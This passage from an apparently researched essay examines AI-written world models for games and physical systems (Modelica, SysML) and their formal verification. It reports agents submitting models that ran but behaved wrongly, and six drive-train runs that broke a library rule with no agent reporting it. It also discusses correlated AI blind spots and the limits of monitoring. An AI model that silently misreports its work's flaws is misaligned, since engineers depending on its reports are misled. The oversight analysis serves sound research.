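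The expected harm is the harm from omitting the rule multiplied by the probability that the test fails to detect the omission. Here that is 0.091 × 0.36, or about 3 percentage points. Testing 180 random games would cut the probability of failing to detect the omission to 1%.

Accuracy averaged over random play is therefore a poor measure of a model for planning. The planner searches for unusual states that give it an advantage, much as an optimizer moves to the edge of a model's tested range. Testing on skilled play helps a lot. In a game that Aguilar Martín built for the purpose, 2,000 random games revealed no error in a faulty model, but replacing one of them with a game played by a trusted planner exposed an error. This remedy requires a planner that can already find the states that need testing.

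The problem did not appear in small games when the language model had the complete rules. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked a generated model against all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect a planner. When a rule was missing, GPT-5.4 models did not infer it even when shown more examples of play. This limit may already be out of date, since the newer agents in *Algebraic World Model* inferred many rules by choosing their own experiments.

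### Language models that write Modelica and SysML

In 2025, getting AI-written Modelica code to compile was still a large part of the problem. *ModiGen* (2025) reported gains of up to 22.86% in the share of Modelica components that simulated and 18.65% in the share that passed functional tests. In *Automating Modelica Module Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), the basic logic modules that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for building controls always compiled, while GPT-4o consistently failed when given no examples.

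Agents can now correct invalid models by reading error messages and trying again. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues, 2026), four language models turned 151 descriptions into SysML v2. A commercial tool accepted 51% of the first attempts, and all 604 models after at most seven rounds of repair. But the study didn't test whether the SysML models described the intended systems. The descriptions come from *A System Model Generation Benchmark from Natural Language Requirements* (2025), which does score correctness, by having language models compare claims about each generated model with claims about a reference model. *Automated Semantic Fault Localization in SysML v2* (2026) still calls human oversight a critical dependency for such work.

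*Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (Stürmer, Knack and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest gap between code that runs and code that is right. Language models wrote Modelica code from descriptions of pumps, pipes and tanks. With a loop that let an agent keep trying until its code ran, 92% of the code for individual components ran, but no component in the resulting simulations came within 5% of its reference curve. The loop tested only whether the code ran, so the agent got no feedback on the physics.

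*Beyond Executable Models* (Wang, 2026) evaluated agents on 232 tasks, using separate tests that the agents couldn't see. In 132 of the tasks, the agent repaired a broken model, which only had to run. In another 50, the agent built a model from a description, and the model also had to behave correctly in fixed scenarios. Before using these tests, Wang confirmed that they accepted a known good answer and rejected models that ran but behaved wrongly.

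*LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (Frochte and Schmidt, 2026) tested 16 language models in October. The agents received a short description of a device and recordings of its behavior, and had to build a Modelica model from library components. Four of the devices were simulated, ranging from a weight on a spring to a battery-driven drive train. A Modelica model passed if it met the library requirement and its error was at most √2 times the measurement noise, which allows a systematic error as large as the noise.

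| Study (2026) | Models behind the results | Accepted or runs | Judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaVoie and colleagues, July | GPT-5.2 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two others | 100% after repair | Not tested |
| Stürmer and colleagues, July | Kimi K2.5 as an agent | 92% of component code | 0% |
| Wang, August | Claude Sonnet 5 | 95–99% of repaired models | 52–64% of models built from a description |
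| Frochte and Schmidt, October | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% across the nine best language models | 100% for these two, 58% across the nine best |

The tasks differ too much for these rows to show a trend, but the last row shows that the best agents can now do this job for textbook-sized systems. Results also depend on the software around the language model. The lower figure for Wang's generated models comes from Claude Code, and the higher one from Wang's own program. That program keeps a list of requirements and ties each simulation to the version of the model that produced it. On the 38 hardest of these tasks, Claude Code submitted 21 models that ran but behaved wrongly, while Wang's program submitted four. Wang ran each task only once, and notes that passing is not formal verification.

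### An accurate model of a motor that creates energy

One model of the drive train fit the data well but got the physics wrong. Its error was at most 1.03 times the noise in every experiment the agent received, and it also passed five experiments that no agent had seen. But Frochte and Schmidt added up the energy over 20 seconds and found that the modeled motor took in 31.4 kilojoules and put out 59.2.

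The equations show why the measurements couldn't reveal this. If U is the voltage, R the resistance, L the inductance, i the current and ω the speed, a motor obeys

L di/dt = U − R i − kₑ ω, with torque = kₜ i

For this kind of motor kₑ and kₜ are equal, and Modelica's library component uses one constant for both. The agent built the motor from simpler blocks and fitted the constants separately, getting kₑ = 0.614 and kₜ = 1.158. Only current and speed were measured. Multiplying U, R, L and kₑ by the same factor doesn't change the current, so the torque and speed don't change either. But the ratio of mechanical to electrical power is kₜ/kₑ, here about 1.89.

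The model's resistance is also about 1.87 times too low. The heat in the windings is R i², so a proof that the motor stays cool would include only about 53% of the real heat. Checking the power balance reveals the error at once, but more recordings of current and speed would not.

Of the 68 models with such a motor or similar converter, only this one had the fault, and the smallest language model tested wrote it. The faulty model had failed the library rule for another reason, but Frochte and Schmidt showed that a version with a permitted battery would have passed. Conservation of energy is easy to check automatically, and a world-model language could require the check, but other errors don't violate any physical law.

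### What cheap models make possible

Language model use in Aguilar Martín's experiments cost about $2 in total. At that price, engineers can request many models of the same system and compare how they differ. The successful drive train models, for example, contained two kinds of friction between them. Resistance grew with speed in one kind and was constant at about 17 newton-meters in the other, so an engineer who requested only one model would have seen only one possibility.

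We can then require a proof to hold for all the candidates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a similar rule for agents that learn by trial and error. The agent keeps a set of models that fit its data, and accepts a new way of acting only if it is certified as an improvement under every model in the set.

AI can also search for a model's mistakes. Pan and colleagues put one wrong rule into a correct model of a game and asked Opus 5.5 to find a situation in which the model's prediction was wrong. Opus was given the model and its proof, and could also play the game. It succeeded in 16 of 42 attempts. With a list of the rules that the proof relied on, it succeeded in 29, almost as often as when the researchers told it which rule was wrong (30). Such a list is useful and any proof system could easily provide one, but it can't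 include a phenomenon that the model has no rule for.

Researchers could also measure how far a learned model's predictions are from reality and give the verifier that figure instead of an expert's guess at ε, the chance of a model error at each step. Delgrange's example is a delivery robot in a warehouse. After training mostly in the main corridor, the robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but forklifts use it. An error measured in the corridor doesn't show how accurate the model is on the shortcut, so the verifier should mark that route as uncertified until the robot has enough data. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda and notes that current error estimates often assume that the robot has explored everything or that its data won't change.

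### Measurements may be the scarce input

The recordings don't clearly distinguish constant friction from friction that grows with speed, because the drive train's speed stayed within 15% of its average. Over that range, friction that grows with speed varies only between about 14 and 17 newton-meters, while the brake applies between 50 and 600. A constant friction of 17.36 newton-meters therefore fits within the agreed accuracy. Clearly distinguishing the two would require recordings under a load that brings the drive almost to a standstill, at about four times the current.

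If the drive holds up a load that exerts 10 newton-meters and the power fails, constant friction keeps the load in place, but friction that grows with speed is zero at rest, so the load starts to sink. We can't find out which is true by writing more models. Someone has to run the machine close to a standstill, and the owner may refuse because of the risk of damage.

For larger systems, the missing data can be much harder to get. After the Iberian blackout, some plant owners had no recordings showing why their plants disconnected. An AI system could write a model of each of those plants in an afternoon, but it would have to guess the relay settings.

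### Agreement between AI-written models

If five engineers each have an independent 10% chance of overlooking something, the chance that all five overlook it is one in 100,000. AI-written models may give much less protection, because language models are trained on similar texts and so may tend to overlook the same things.

Frochte and Schmidt found that agents using language models from different vendors can make the same modeling error. On one task, eight runs with models from four vendors got a mass wrong by between 2.47% and 2.64%, and two of them agreed to four significant figures. On another task, eight runs all estimated a mass about 1% too low. The recordings gave the force on the device at regular intervals, and in all 16 runs the agents connected these values with straight lines. That made each sudden push gradual and delayed it, and the estimated mass shifted to compensate.

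An engineer who compared the eight models only with each other would have taken their agreement as confirmation. Comparing them with the measurements exposed the problem, because their errors were well above the noise. The same concern applies when one language model audits another's work, as in the SysML benchmark that uses language models as judges. An AI reviewer is unlikely to check for a phenomenon that is missing from every model's training data.

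### People still have to audit the assumptions

ARIA expects human attention to become more important as AI takes over the proofs. Ammann writes in the programme's 2026 thesis that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that people need to understand and audit these carefully. Part of the programme therefore develops tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples, so a small team can supervise many agents.

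Checking the models looks manageable for the 25 games. The Lean models contain 1,374 theorems, but a person has to read only the 220 rules. A model of a grid or a factory takes much more work to check. If an expert needs five minutes to check one equation against the real equipment, a model with 100,000 equations takes more than 8,000 hours, or between four and five years of full-time work. Component libraries reduce this work because people can check a component once and reuse it, but they still have to check every parameter and connection.

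The experiments already show signs of this bottleneck. LaVoie and colleagues produced 604 accepted SysML models and left their meaning for later work. Frochte and Schmidt's fifth device was a real switching magnet, and its builder read only seven of the delivered models closely. Two of these behaved so similarly that the builder couldn't tell them apart from their curves, and no behavioral test separated them. The builder could adapt one to a new design because its parts and dimensions corresponded to the magnet, while the other had fitted numbers that corresponded to nothing in the device.

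The agents' own reports don't replace such a reading. Six models of the drive train fitted the data but broke the library rule, and the agents didn't report this for any of them. In 39 other runs, the agent delivered a model whose error was too large even on the data used to fit it. In 23 of those runs, the agent reported the error or a limitation of the model.

The client was partly to blame, because the task gave the noise level but not the largest acceptable error. When Frochte and Schmidt repeated some of the failed tasks with that limit stated, 13 of 24 runs succeeded, compared with none of nine under the original wording. This supports Ammann's view that specifications deserve more care, and writing one sentence takes much less work than reading a model.

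How much auditing people can leave to AI depends on how far they can trust it. Ammann assumes that AI agents can help a great deal without blind trust, but lists their reliability and alignment as an open question. A proof checker can reject an agent's invalid proof, but it won't catch an agent that assumes something convenient and proves the rest correctly.

### Games and environments that respond to the AI

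The games in these studies are unusually well suited to learning a model. A program contains each game's complete rules, and an agent can restart the game and try again. Researchers can compare a learned model with the program, or search every position if the game is small. Pan and colleagues say they have yet to test environments with chance, delayed feedback or more hidden information.

A game's rules also stay the same when the player gets better. In an open environment, an AI system's actions can make its world model wrong, because people notice what the system does and change their behavior. For example, other drivers may become more aggressive around cautious self-driving cars.

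For example, suppose an old thermostat kept the heated room at 20 °C for years, and an AI system learned an accurate model from the recordings. The AI system now keeps the room at 15 °C to save energy. The occupant gets cold and plugs in a 500 W portable heater. If the heater stays on, it is 0 °C outside and the walls conduct 8 watts per degree, the room will warm toward 62.5 °C, well above the 50 °C limit. The recordings contained no portable heater because nobody had needed one at 20 °C.

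No number of extra recordings from the old thermostat would have helped. The researchers also can't replay the same winter to try another policy, because the occupant now owns a heater. A monitor could detect the change. When Pan and colleagues altered the effect of a click in one game, the learned rules rejected all 4,031 test moves. But that change was large, with each click affecting at least 110 cells instead of 38.

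An engineer could model the occupant as nondeterministic, allowing any heater that an ordinary socket can supply. That is sound, but with up to 3,000 W of extra heat, the engineer could not prove any useful temperature limit. A circuit breaker that limits the total power of everything plugged in, including the main heater, to 200 W would restore the 45 °C proof, as long as nobody brings in heat from another source.
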